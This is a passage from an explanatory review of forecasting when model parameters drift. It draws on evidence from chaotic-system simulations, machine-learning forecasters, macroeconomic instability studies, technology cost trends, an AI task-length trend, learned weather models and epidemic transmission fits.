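Across six simulated systems, the method matched or beat four alternatives at every noise level. Its R² was above 0.9 for five systems when the noise variance was at most a tenth of the signal variance. For the sine map, it needed much cleaner data to reach an R² of 0.8. The simple version, which uses only means and variances, nearly always beat the three older and more elaborate methods. Part of the full method's advantage over the simple version comes from the choice of systems, because Owens and colleagues chose four of the six after finding that the simple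 version failed on them and at least one other method worked.

The method works only under certain conditions:

- Each window has to cover at least about one circuit of the system's usual path, but must be much shorter than a cycle of the drifting parameter.
- The drift must be large enough to change at least one of the statistics.
- That statistic must keep rising or keep falling as the parameter increases. If it rises and then falls, two different parameter values give the same reading.

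A high R² also does not mean that the method has recovered the parameter's actual values. R² would be the same if the estimate fell when the parameter rose, or if it were on a different scale. An analyst who wants to use the estimate in a forecasting equation first needs some known parameter values to calibrate it.

The delay also causes problems for forecasting. In the Lorenz test, each window covers 10 time units, so its centre is 5 units before the latest observation. The parameter can change by up to about 2.5 in those 5 units. In Orrell's experiment, an error of only 0.1 in the same parameter spoiled the forecasts.

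### Machine-learning forecasters

Most machine-learning forecasters of nonlinear systems learn from data recorded at one fixed parameter value, according to *RC Prediction* (2026), which describes a software package for reservoir computing. In reservoir computing, a fixed random network turns the input into many signals, and training fits only the weights that combine them into a forecast. A "parameter-aware" version also takes the parameter as an input and trains on series from several parameter values, so it can estimate the value at which the system's behaviour will change abruptly. *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* (2022) used reservoir computing to anticipate such changes in systems with drifting parameters, including the Lorenz system.

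Newer forecasting models are trained on many systems and then forecast an unfamiliar series without further fitting. *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) tests models of this kind on the Rössler system, whose three variables cycle regularly or move chaotically depending on a parameter. In the test, the parameter moves back and forth across the boundary between regular and chaotic motion.

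One of their models, DynaBase, searches the supplied record for the moment most similar to the present and predicts a next step similar to the one that followed it. The team included the parameter in the record as an extra variable and, after each forecast step, replaced its predicted value with the true one. DynaBase reproduced both the regular and the chaotic behaviour at the right times. Google's TimesFM-3 did not, even though it also received the future parameter values.

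In the running example, knowing the future path of g reduces the typical error at forty steps from 1.32 to 0.32. The forecaster in the Rössler test also knows the future path of the drifting parameter, so the test does not show how well either model would forecast if the drift were unknown.

DynaBase reproduced the general pattern of behaviour well, but a model can do this without making accurate predictions at particular times. On real electricity data, its average error was 2.8 times that of a naïve forecast, compared with 1.1 times for TimesFM-3.

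These studies provide little information about how error grows with the horizon. Hemmer and colleagues scored whole forecasts of hundreds or thousands of steps, and Chakraborty and colleagues averaged over 30 days, so neither study gives a skill horizon. Cenci and colleagues compared errors at each horizon, but after a single jump in the parameters rather than during continuing drift.

### Right equations, mild noise and smooth drift

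Simulated tests often give the forecaster nearly the right equations. In the epidemic test, the candidate terms included the product of the numbers of susceptible and infected people, which is the form transmission takes in the true equations. With real data, the right term may be missing, and a fitted coefficient may then vary to compensate for the wrong equations rather than because the true parameter is drifting.

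The noise is often mild too. When transmission is constant, the epidemic model settles at several hundred susceptible people, and the strongest random disturbance in the stated design would add up to only about two people over 30 days. Chakraborty and colleagues also smoothed each series before fitting. Owens and colleagues used much heavier noise but added it to the measurements, so it did not disturb the systems themselves.

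Smooth cycles are a convenient form of drift because the parameter keeps returning to values in the training data. A steady trend eventually takes it outside that range, and Hemmer and colleagues expect their forecasts to get worse when that happens. After learning from the first tenth of a record, which covered 29% of the parameter's range, the slow-feature method still tracked the rest of the record well in two of three systems.

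Even smooth drift can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026) that a system can tip when a parameter crosses a bifurcation, or simply when the parameter changes too fast for the system to keep up. In the second case, a model trained at several fixed parameter values could be accurate at each and still fail to predict the abrupt change, because its training data would not show the effect of the parameter's speed.

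## Forecasts re-run on economic and technology records

Historical records contain whatever drift, breaks and noise occurred, which a simulation can only imitate. To test a forecasting method on these records, an analyst runs the rolling-origin test described earlier, fitting the model at each past date to the data up to then and scoring its forecasts against the recorded outcomes. Economists call such forecasts "pseudo out-of-sample" because the model is fitted without the later data, but the analyst may already know them.

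### Revised data and hindsight

Statistical agencies often revise economic figures long after first publishing them, so an analyst who re-runs a 1985 forecast on today's data uses figures that nobody had in 1985. The actual value that a forecast is compared with also depends on the revision, so Rossi compared inflation forecasts with the second revision of each figure, taken from a data set that preserves earlier versions.

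Hindsight can also influence the choice of method. An analyst who runs independent tests of 20 worthless predictors, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to work. Withholding the later data from each model does not prevent this, because the analyst sees all the scores before choosing which model to report.

Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, gives an example of how misleading a retrospective choice can be. The table covers forecasts of American GDP growth four quarters ahead. Each value is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of a model that adds an extra predictor to past GDP growth, divided by the MSFE of a model that uses only past GDP growth. Values below 1 mean the extra predictor reduced the error.

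| Extra predictor | 1971–1984 | 1985–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Funds rate | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| 90-day Treasury bill rate | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Gap between long-term and short-term interest rates | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| Return on shares, after inflation | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Growth in house prices | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Growth in the real money supply | 0.57 | 1.41 |

The interest-rate gap halved the error before 1985 and more than doubled it afterwards. In hindsight, a forecaster should have used this gap until 1984 and then switched to house prices, but could not have known this from the data available in 1984. According to Stock, simple rules such as "use whichever model did best over the past two years" forecast poorly because they often pick a model that was merely lucky. Averaging the forecasts of many models has given more promising results, since the models' relationships with GDP tend to change at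 different times.

Annual GDP growth in the United States also became less volatile, with its standard deviation falling from 2.7% in the 1970s to 1.5% in 1990–2001. When the reference forecast has smaller errors, the same mistake in a coefficient produces a larger ratio. That could exaggerate the later losses in the table but could not by itself turn a gain into a loss.

### Seventy-six monthly American series

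Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested thousands of relationships, which left less room for picking favourable cases. They collected 76 monthly series for 1959–1993, covering output, employment, orders, inventories, prices, interest rates, money and a few other subjects. Using each series to help predict each of the others gave 5,700 pairs. For each pair, a model predicted next month's value of one series from the last six values of both.

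At the 10% level, a version of the Nyblom test rejected constant coefficients in more than 70% of the pairs, and the Quandt search for a single break rejected them in about 60%. The CUSUM tests had low rejection rates, which suggests that the slopes changed more than the intercepts. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81, and at the edges of the range searched.

These 5,700 results are far from independent. One change in the behaviour of inflation can cause a rejection in every pair that has inflation as its outcome, and for five of the seven price series, the Quandt search rejected constancy in all 75 pairs with that series as the outcome. The results also depend on the test. In models that used only a series' own past, the Quandt search rejected constancy for half the series at the 5% level, but the Nyblom test for only 20%. Correcting for changing noise reduced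 that 20% to about the normal rate of false alarms, although Stock and Watson suspect that the corrected test has less power. The published version, *Evidence on structural instability in macroeconomic time series relations* (1996), also reports substantial instability in a significant fraction of the models.

Stock and Watson then checked whether models that adapt to change would have forecast better. They fitted each model to data up to the end of 1978 and forecast one month ahead for the next 180 months, treating the coefficients in four ways:

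- keep the 1978 values permanently
- re-estimate every month on an expanding window
- re-estimate every month on a rolling window of 120 or 240 months
- track the coefficients with a Kalman filter, assuming that they follow random walks at one of four speeds

Each of these eight models had one version that used only the series' own past and another that also used the second series, making sixteen versions in total.

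A fixed or expanding-window model had the lowest MSFE in 57% of the pairs, although only four of the sixteen models were of these types. A two-series Kalman filter model had the lowest MSFE in 10%. Filters that assumed fast change were rarely the best. The adaptive models did about equally well whether or not the Nyblom test had found instability before 1979.

The expanding window was the safest choice. The MSFE of its two-series version was within 1.4% of the best model's in half of the pairs and within 8.7% in 99% of them. Never updating the coefficients was riskier. For one series, the fixed autoregression's MSFE was 16% higher than the expanding-window version's.

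### Why detecting a break may not improve a forecast

Tests can find widespread parameter instability even when adapting to it improves forecasts only slightly. A test can combine weak evidence from the whole record, whereas a forecaster who adapts gains only a little at each step and has to accept noisier parameter estimates.

Suppose a predictor and the noise each have variance 1, and the predictor's coefficient jumps by 0.27 halfway through a 420-month record. A Chow test of that coefficient at the correct date would detect the jump about 80% of the time. A forecaster who ignores the jump uses a coefficient about halfway between the old and new values. That coefficient error of about 0.14 adds only 1.9% to the one-month MSFE.

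The forecaster could remove that error by discarding the first 210 months. But Stock and Watson's two-series model has 13 coefficients, and estimating them from half the data adds about 3.1% to the MSFE, so even a forecaster who knew the date of the break would do better to ignore it. With a 120-month rolling window, estimation noise adds about 11% to the MSFE, compared with 3–5% for the expanding window. The short window would be better only if drift added roughly another 6% or more to the expanding window's MSFE.

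The one-month horizon also limited what adaptive models could gain. In the running example, steady drift does far more harm at twenty steps than at one, so Stock and Watson's comparison provides little evidence about longer forecasts. Their filters also applied one assumed speed of change to all the coefficients in a model, because estimating the speed for thousands of models was impractical at the time.

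Even a stable statistical link may be too weak to improve forecasts. Over the whole record, the second series had a significant link to the outcome in 58% of the pairs, but adding it improved the expanding-window forecasts in only 38%. Oil prices significantly predicted only 23% of the other series over the full period, but 61% of their relationships failed the Quandt test, so oil prices may have been useful for a while and then stopped being so. In *Advances in Forecasting under Instability*, Rossi (2013) describes a similar pattern across the forecasting literature, where several predictors work well, but only sporadically.

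### Inflation, share prices and exchange rates

Archived forecasts avoid some problems of hindsight because forecasters issued them before the outcomes. For example, Rossi compared Federal Reserve and survey forecasts of inflation, which were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades. Their horizon was only two quarters, so forecasters could have noticed each miss within about half a year, but they kept missing in the same direction for much longer.

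Forecasters who adapt slowly to a drifting parameter would make such errors. Rossi cites studies in which both the long-run trend of inflation and the coefficients linking inflation to unemployment changed over time. However, the oil shocks could also explain the misses of the 1970s. These forecasts include much human judgement, so there is no single fitted model whose parameters an analyst could test.

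The recession of 2007–2009 is weaker evidence of drift, because one very large shock could explain why forecasts suddenly failed. Forecasts of output growth three quarters ahead were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, then greatly underestimated the fall. The survey's forecasts missed by more than the Federal Reserve's during the crisis, but the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery by more. Rossi also cites research finding that the predictors that would have been useful in the crisis differed from those that worked in normal times, which suggests the relationships also changed somewhat.

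Predictors of the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, have an especially poor record. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch found in 2008 that most models that had once worked well, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, had come to predict the premium less accurately than its historical average did. Oil prices helped predict share prices in the 1970s but later stopped doing so. Rossi reports that exchange-rate models also predict well in some periods and not in others.

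In financial markets, acting on a forecast can destroy the pattern it relies on. If investors discover that a signal predicts high returns, they will buy shares when they see it, which raises prices immediately and lowers later returns. Similarly, if a central bank reacts to every predictable rise in inflation, only unpredictable changes may remain. Re-running a forecast on past records doesn't capture these reactions, because nobody traded or set interest rates based on it.

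### Window lengths for inflation and volatility

Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, compared estimation windows on American inflation, measured monthly as the 12-month rise in consumer prices. The table covers forecasts from 1988 to 2017 and gives each mean squared forecast error (MSFE) relative to that of an expanding window. The autoregression predicts inflation from its own recent values, while the plain average forecasts the mean of the window.

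| Window (months) | Autoregression, 1 month ahead | Autoregression, 6 months ahead | Plain average, 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| 120 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 180 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 240 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 360 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.17 |

The plain average does best with the shortest window, because the longer ones include the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. The autoregression adjusts to the current level through the latest inflation figures. Estimating its coefficients takes many observations, and dropping data more than 20 years old improves it by only 3–5%. Even with its best window, the plain average has an MSFE about 40 times that of the autoregression. A drifting mean therefore doesn't always require a short window, because a model can also follow the mean through recent values of the series.

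Hassler and Pohle recommend a window of 120 to 240 months for inflation, to balance noisy estimates against gradual structural change. In this one record, however, the differences between the medium and long windows are too small to be strong evidence of drift. Window length mattered even less for forecasts of the daily volatility of the S&P 500 share index from 2000 to 2018. Windows of 250 to 1,000 days gave almost equal errors, and for the autoregression an expanding window was slightly better than all of these.

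In the same study, the effect of estimation error on forecasts clearly grew with the horizon. In a "long memory" model, the effects of a shock fade very slowly, at a speed set by a parameter d. With a 180-month window of inflation data, models that estimated d had MSFEs about 1% higher than a model that assumed d = 0.5 when forecasting one month ahead, and 21–80% higher when forecasting 48 months ahead. The assumed value was unlikely to be exactly right, but unlike the estimates, it did not change with chance fluctuations in each window.

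### Iterated and direct forecasts

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, found that errors grew more slowly with the horizon for iterated forecasts than for direct ones in most of 170 monthly American series. The reverse might be expected, because an iterated forecast feeds its own output back into the model. They made forecasts from 1979 to 2002, re-estimating the models each month on an expanding window. The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's MSFE to the iterated forecast's, so values above 1 favour iteration.

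| Series and number of past values in the model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 series, 4 values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 series, 12 values | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Prices, wages and money, 4 values | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 values | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The advantage of iteration generally increased with the horizon. A one-step model gives more precise estimates, and in most series this precision outweighed any accumulated error from a slightly wrong model. Direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half of the period, when more data had made their estimates less noisy.

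The exceptions were prices, wages and money, for which direct forecasts were more accurate in the models with four past values. Past changes in these series have effects that fade slowly. A model with four values omits most of that influence, and the iterated forecast repeats the omission at every step. With 12 past values, the advantage of direct forecasts disappeared. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann studied the same 170 series in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Their theory and simulations showed a similar pattern, in which iterated forecasts are more accurate when estimation error is the main problem, as in short samples and at long horizons, but direct forecasts may be more accurate when the model's dynamics are wrong.

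Marcellino and colleagues did not separate drifting series from stable ones, so their comparison does not show which method works better under parameter drift. As noted earlier, direct forecasts have a disadvantage under drift because their newest complete training example is h steps old.

*The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) examined how errors accumulate when the length of each forecast step changes. Moreira forecast a year of Portuguese public spending on IT services, using records from 2012 to 2024 at six resolutions from annual to daily. A one-year forecast takes 12 steps with monthly data and 365 with daily data. Holt-Winters smoothing, which extrapolates a trend and a seasonal pattern, missed total annual spending by an average of 426% with daily data. Linear regression missed it by 16–17% at every resolution.

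Moreira attributes the failures to parameter errors that compound exponentially over many steps. But the formula behind this explanation describes an autoregression, and in a mean-reverting autoregression the error from a slightly wrong coefficient eventually fades, as in the earlier example. Using smaller steps does not by itself increase the forecast error for a growing quantity either. If the forecaster in the running example splits each step into 30, the forecast stays the same, because the estimated growth over the window depends only on the first and last values.

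One neural network in the study missed the total by 20% with monthly data, 36% with two-weekly data and only 4% with daily data. Moreira trained it from a single random starting point, so its ranking could partly be luck. The results support a narrower claim than exponential growth in error, namely that some models become much worse when they forecast in many small steps, and that their one-step fit does little to reveal this.

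### The costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested whether a constant rate of change could account for the errors of long forecasts. They began with yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly over the full record. Most are chemicals, but the set also includes transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing and milk. This selection involves some hindsight, because a technology whose costs fell and then rose again could be excluded. The sample may therefore understate how often trends reverse.

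Many of the series have only 15 or 20 values, so Farmer and Lafond estimated each rate from just the last five yearly changes, which require six years of data. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. To combine technologies with very different amounts of noise, they divided each error by the noise level estimated from the same five changes. If the rate is constant and the shocks are independent, the average squared value of this normalised error at a horizon of τ years, with a window of m changes, should be

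[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

The first factor allows for uncertainty in the noise estimate and equals 2 when m = 5. The second is the h + h²/W from the running example. For m = 5, their product is 2.4 at a horizon of one year and 200 at twenty years.

The real errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m for horizons up to 20 years, but they were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched their size by assuming that 63% of each year's random shock carries over into the next year's change. Over a long period, shocks correlated this way add up to nearly twice the variance of independent shocks of the same size.

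Overlapping forecasts have related errors, so an ordinary significance test would be misleading. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated many copies of the whole data set, with constant rates and correlated shocks, and forecast each copy in the same way. The real errors lay within the range of 95% of the copies at every horizon, though only just at one year. Constant rates are therefore enough to explain how the errors grew, without any drift.

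The record does not rule out drift either. Farmer and Lafond chose 63% to fit the forecast errors. Estimates from the individual series average only about 25%, and at that value the model did not reproduce the distribution of errors. The difference may arise partly because estimates from such short series are unreliable, but a slowly changing rate could also explain part of it, because it too makes neighbouring yearly changes resemble each other.

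The shape of the error curve is evidence against strong drift. With independent shocks and a five-year window, if the rate drifted fast enough to double the squared error at 20 years, it would raise the squared error by only about 5% at one year, 25% at five and 50% at ten. The curve would be steeper than τ + τ²/m, and Farmer and Lafond saw no clear sign of this.

Their comparison of windows is also consistent with constant rates. Errors fell by roughly the expected amount as the window lengthened from 4 to 16 yearly changes. If rates had wandered quickly, older data would at some point have made the forecasts worse. By the earlier formula for the best window, σ√(3/q), a best window of at least 16 years means that q, the variance of the yearly changes in the rate, is at most about 1.2% of the noise variance. Drift at that limit would add about 40% to the squared error at 20 years, so the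 comparison doesn't rule out drift large enough to matter for long-range forecasts.

There is also less evidence at long horizons. Judging by the lengths of the series, only nine technologies can supply any 20-year forecasts, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon are for the cost of American milk. Farmer and Lafond report that weighting every technology equally did not change the overall pattern. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast. This could be because progress gradually slowed, but with so few series it could also be due to chance.

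Even with a constant rate, allowing for estimation error and correlated shocks makes a forecast much less certain. From 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a probability of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Treating the estimated rate as exact and the shocks as independent would have given about 0.3%.

### A trend that appears to have sped up

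The length of tasks that AI systems can complete may not be growing at a constant rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

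In March 2025, the best systems could complete tasks of about one hour. If that length had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but public models had reached up to 27 hours by then.

This comparison mixes any change in the trend with a change of tasks, because the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set. Scoring the same systems on both sets would show how much changing the tasks alone alters the estimates. An analyst could then refit the trend on a fixed set and test for a break at an unknown date. A shorter doubling time on the same tasks would be much stronger evidence that the rate had changed.

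## Weather and epidemic forecasts in regular use

Weather services issue new forecasts every day, and health agencies in the United States and England collect epidemic forecasts every week during the winter. Unlike forecasts re-run on historical records, these cannot benefit from hindsight. The physical laws that govern the atmosphere do not change, but its present state is hard to measure. In an epidemic, by contrast, the most important parameter is the transmission rate (how quickly infected people pass on the disease), which can change within days when people avoid crowds or a government imposes a lockdown.

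### The skill horizon of weather forecasts

*The Forecast Skill Horizon* (2015), by researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, reports how far ahead the centre's ensemble forecasts had any skill. An ensemble is a set of forecasts whose spread gives a probability for each outcome. The skill horizon is the lead time at which the ensemble stops being more skilful than the climatological distribution. The researchers measured skill with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

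In a year of 32-day forecasts, the average skill horizon was 16 to 23 days for conditions at one grid point and one moment. It was considerably longer for averages over a period or a region, because small and short-lived errors partly cancel. Meteorologists had thought the limit was about two weeks. The researchers credit the longer horizon to probabilistic forecasting, better measurements of initial conditions, and models that include the ocean.

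The horizons of five to nine days calculated earlier from the error-growth laws apply to single forecasts, so they are not comparable with these figures. A single forecast keeps predicting definite highs and lows after it has lost all useful information, so it eventually does worse than climatology. The members of a good ensemble instead spread out until they resemble climatology, and the skill falls towards zero. The 16 to 23 days also mark the last detectable skill, so the forecasts stop being useful sooner for a user who needs a clear advantage over climatology.

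### Model error at the European centre

Forecast records can help to separate the effects of a wrong starting state from those of a wrong model. Bednář and Kantz did this for the European centre's forecasts of the 500 hPa height over the northern hemisphere from 1987 to 2011. They calculated two error curves for each year:

- The first compares forecasts issued one day apart for the same target date. Both come from the same model, so the difference between them shows how an error in the starting state grows.
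- The second compares forecasts with a later reconstruction of the actual weather, so it contains both initial error and model error.

Bednář and Kantz fitted Dalcher and Kalnay's law to both sets of curves. Ten days of forecasts are not enough to estimate the growth rate λ and the new model error β separately, because overestimating one leads to underestimating the other. They therefore fixed λ at 0.35 per day. With that value, β fell by 40% over the 25 years, from 5.6 to 3.4 metres per day. The initial error fell even more, from about 16 metres to 6.

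Leith's simpler law, which ignores the ceiling on the error, gives a rough estimate of each improvement's contribution. With these values, the one-day error falls from about 29 metres to 13, and the better starting state accounts for about 85% of the gain. The better model's share grows with the horizon and reaches almost 30% at three days.

Both model error and small-scale errors raise the estimate of β, as in the simulations by Bednář and Kantz. The estimate stayed near 2.8 metres per day even when forecasts from the same model were compared. By 2011 the two values of β were close, so faults in the model may explain only a small part of the remaining 3.4 metres. The centre kept improving its model during these years, so the fall in β is not evidence of parameter drift.

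### Simple weather models fitted to the 1950s

A physical model calculates the weather from laws that hold in any climate. The coefficients of a statistical model instead summarise how the weather behaved during the training period, so their best values can change as the climate warms.

*Concept drift of simple forecast models* (Zhou, 2025) measured this effect with linear models of daily pressure and temperature. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical observations with a modern weather model. At each point on the map, Zhou fitted one set of coefficients to the 1950s and another to the 2000s, then scored both on 2020–2024. Both sets had the same forecasting task, so the comparison tests the effect of model age.

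The older coefficients increased forecast error surprisingly little. Over western Europe, using the 1950s coefficients raised the typical error by 0.09% in a model that predicts tomorrow's pressure from today's. The increase was 0.25% in a model that also used pressure differences between neighbouring points, although the paper elsewhere gives 1.81% for unfiltered data. Across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the 1950s version did worse at about two thirds of grid points.

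The penalty rose to about 3% when Zhou kept only variations slower than six days. Part of this rise may occur only because slow variations are easier to predict, which makes the same absolute difference a larger share of a smaller error. Many standard filters also smooth each value with data from later days, which a real forecaster would not have.

Local effects can be larger than the hemispheric average. On the Great Plains of North America, the older version's winter temperature error was 0.17°C higher on average and 0.46°C higher during El Niño winters, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm. Some of the extra error could come from poorer training data, since the 1950s record predates weather satellites. The one-day horizon also limits the test, because drift reduces forecast skill most at longer horizons.

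### Learned weather models outside their training climate

Many recent weather models are neural networks trained on decades of reconstructed weather. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), they have begun to rival physical models in forecasts about a month ahead, but can do worse on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, tested how well such a model forecasts when its training data are decades old. They trained Aurora, a network with 1.3 billion parameters, on data from 1959–1968 alone, then scored its forecasts for 1969–2022 without retraining it. For temperature near the ground, the mean squared error six hours ahead rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 squared degrees, an increase of 11% in the typical error. Errors were larger in years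 whose temperatures differed more from those of the training decade, with a correlation of 0.84. This correlation does not establish that the temperature difference caused the larger errors, because both rose over time, and another gradual change, such as new instruments in the weather record, could also have raised the errors.

A second version of Aurora used each newly verified forecast to correct the next ones, and its squared error stayed near 0.25. About 40% of its final advantage over the frozen version had already appeared in the first evaluation period, so decades of warming cannot explain that part. Averaged over the whole test, the corrections cut squared error by 23% for temperature but by less than 2% for wind near the ground.

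One component of the correction is an exponentially weighted average of recent errors at each location. Xiong and colleagues found that a half-life of seven days worked better overall than one, 30 or 90 days. With one update per day, the newest error has a weight of 1 − 2^(−1/7), or about 9%. The short half-life suggests that this component mainly removes errors that last for a few weeks. A much longer half-life would suit a bias caused by decades of warming, because that bias changes very slowly.

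Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested two networks with more recent training data, which ended in 2015 for FourCastNet and 2017 for Pangu-Weather. The networks' forecasts of winter land temperatures for 2020–2025 were too cold and most resembled the climate of 15–20 years earlier. FourCastNet was too cold by 0.35°C two days ahead and 0.45°C nine days ahead. Its hottest nine-day forecasts were too cold by 0.91°C, while its coldest were almost unbiased. The training data contained two to three times as many days at the cold extreme of the present climate as at the hot extreme.

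However, Pangu-Weather's bias shrank from 0.26°C at two days to 0.07°C at nine, which is hard to reconcile with a steady pull towards the old climate. Both models also started from an American weather analysis, but Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5, so differences between the two data sets could explain part of the bias.

Rackow and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested three learned models in the climates of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. All three forecast skilfully in each climate. In the warmer climate of 2049, forecasts from Pangu-Weather and, to a lesser degree, the European centre's AIFS cooled towards the models' training climate. Google DeepMind's GraphCast showed no such cooling in its global average.

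Tests of accuracy also give mixed results. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. It reported that a version trained on data from 1979–2000 hardly changed in skill at forecasting the height of pressure surfaces over the next two decades. It also found that GraphCast lost a few percent of its accuracy five years after its training data ended. *GraphCast* (2022) compared four versions of that model whose training data ended in successive years from 2017 to 2020. The versions with newer data forecast 2021 better, but they also had more training data because all the records began in 1979. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of newer data from that of a longer record.

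In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) compared wind speed forecasts from GraphCast and a newer FourCastNet with measurements at 12 stations. Neither model's error differed significantly between the periods before and after its training data ended. Errors peaked in 2020, after both training periods, and then fell. The European centre's physical model showed the same pattern, which suggests that 2020 was simply a hard year to forecast.

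This test could easily miss a small loss of skill. The typical error was already about 2.7–2.8 metres per second at six hours and rose only to 3.1–3.2 at three days. Much of this error probably comes from fjords and mountains that global models cannot represent, and it would hide a change of a few percent.

A model can have a cold bias and still keep nearly constant accuracy. If random errors are typically 2°C, adding a bias of 0.35°C raises the typical error by only 1.5%. The bias matters more to someone who averages many forecasts or studies heat extremes, because it does not cancel out as random errors do. It also matters in long simulations. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) gave learned models the observed sea temperatures for 1979–2024 and found that some underestimated the warming trend over that period.

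### Atlantic temperatures and the European winter

Seasonal forecasts often depend on statistical links between distant regions, and climate change can alter those links. For example, Atlantic temperatures in the months before winter partly predict the North Atlantic Oscillation, the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland, which affects winter storms and temperatures across Europe.

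Colfescu (2026), in *Forced reorganisation of the North Atlantic SST–NAO relationship*, studied how the link between sea surface temperature (SST) and the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) might change in 40 simulations of one climate model that run to 2099 with high emissions. The average of the runs shows the response to greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and each run's departures from that average show natural variability.

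The natural link between sea temperature and pressure stayed largely intact. Its spatial pattern correlated with the historical pattern at 0.96 in 2015–2039 and 0.87 in 2065–2099. But the link between the average responses of temperature and pressure reversed, from −263 pascals per degree of warming to +306, as the tropical Atlantic warmed faster than the waters further north.

Colfescu trained four kinds of statistical forecast on simulated data for 1950–1999, from a linear regression to neural networks, and never refitted them. All four lost similar amounts of skill in the later periods, so the loss does not depend on the choice of method. But they had little skill even in the historical period, when the best one had a correlation of 0.19 with the outcome, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation.

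Greenhouse gases influence both sea temperature and air pressure, and the reversed coefficient relates those two responses. As with the omitted variable discussed earlier, the coefficient can reverse even if the atmosphere still reacts to the ocean in the same way. Colfescu therefore recommends keeping the same predictor and updating the baseline from which forecasters measure unusual sea temperatures.

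The timing of the reversal is uncertain because the estimate comes from one climate model, which warms more than most. Observations provide only weak evidence. The pressure difference in 2015–2024 averaged 527 pascals above its earlier mean (95% interval 84 to 1,002), but ten winters are too few to establish the cause.

### The growth rate of an epidemic

Epidemics resemble the running example more closely than the weather does. In a simple model, a population of N people contains S who can still catch the disease and I who are infectious. If β is the transmission rate and γ the rate of recovery, the logarithm of I grows each day by

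g = βS/N − γ

An error of δ in this growth rate multiplies the forecast by e^(δh) after h days. If δ is 0.03 per day, the forecast is 23% too high after a week and 2.3 times the correct value after four weeks.

An epidemic's growth rate can change without any parameter drift. As people recover and become immune, the susceptible population S falls and growth slows, but a correct model predicts this. Changes in behaviour or policy, by contrast, alter the transmission rate β. In practice the two causes are hard to tell apart, because if a model has the wrong number of immune people, fitting it to case counts biases the estimate of β to compensate.

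A lockdown acts like a structural break. Suppose infections are growing by 0.10 per day on the log scale, and five days after a forecast is made, a lockdown changes this rate to −0.03. By the formula for a break after the origin, the log error in a two-week forecast is 0.13 × (14 − 5) = 1.17, so the forecast is more than three times the actual number. A forecaster who knew about the planned lockdown could have allowed for it.

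### Refitting transmission every 25 days

Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis (2021), in *On the Transmission Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in a Temperate Climate*, measured how long a fitted transmission rate remained useful during Greece's 2020 Covid-19 epidemic. They held the other parameters fixed and estimated the rate of transmission by people with symptoms in a moving 25-day window. They then ran the model for another 30 days with that rate and recorded when the model's normalised error passed 10%.

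The forecast horizon fell to about a week in March and November, when the epidemic was changing fastest. The horizon exceeded four weeks from April to July, when transmission varied more smoothly. The fitted rate had three peaks, at 0.71 per day in spring, 0.58 in early July and 0.38 in autumn. In an earlier fit to three separate periods, the rate fell from 0.61 to 0.16 per day after the March lockdown.

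Four weeks is a long horizon. In the simple growth model, a forecast stays within 10% for 28 days only if the error in the growth rate is less than 0.0034 per day. The long horizon in spring and early summer may partly reflect low mortality. Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis fitted the model to deaths, and their equations use total deaths since the start of the epidemic, which barely change and are easy to forecast when few people are dying.

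The researchers made these forecasts retrospectively. They chose which parameters to hold fixed after studying data up to the end of May, so their forecasts for March used information from later months. They also set a limit on the error without comparing the model with a simple reference forecast, so the study gives no skill horizon in the stricter sense.

### Transmission as a random walk

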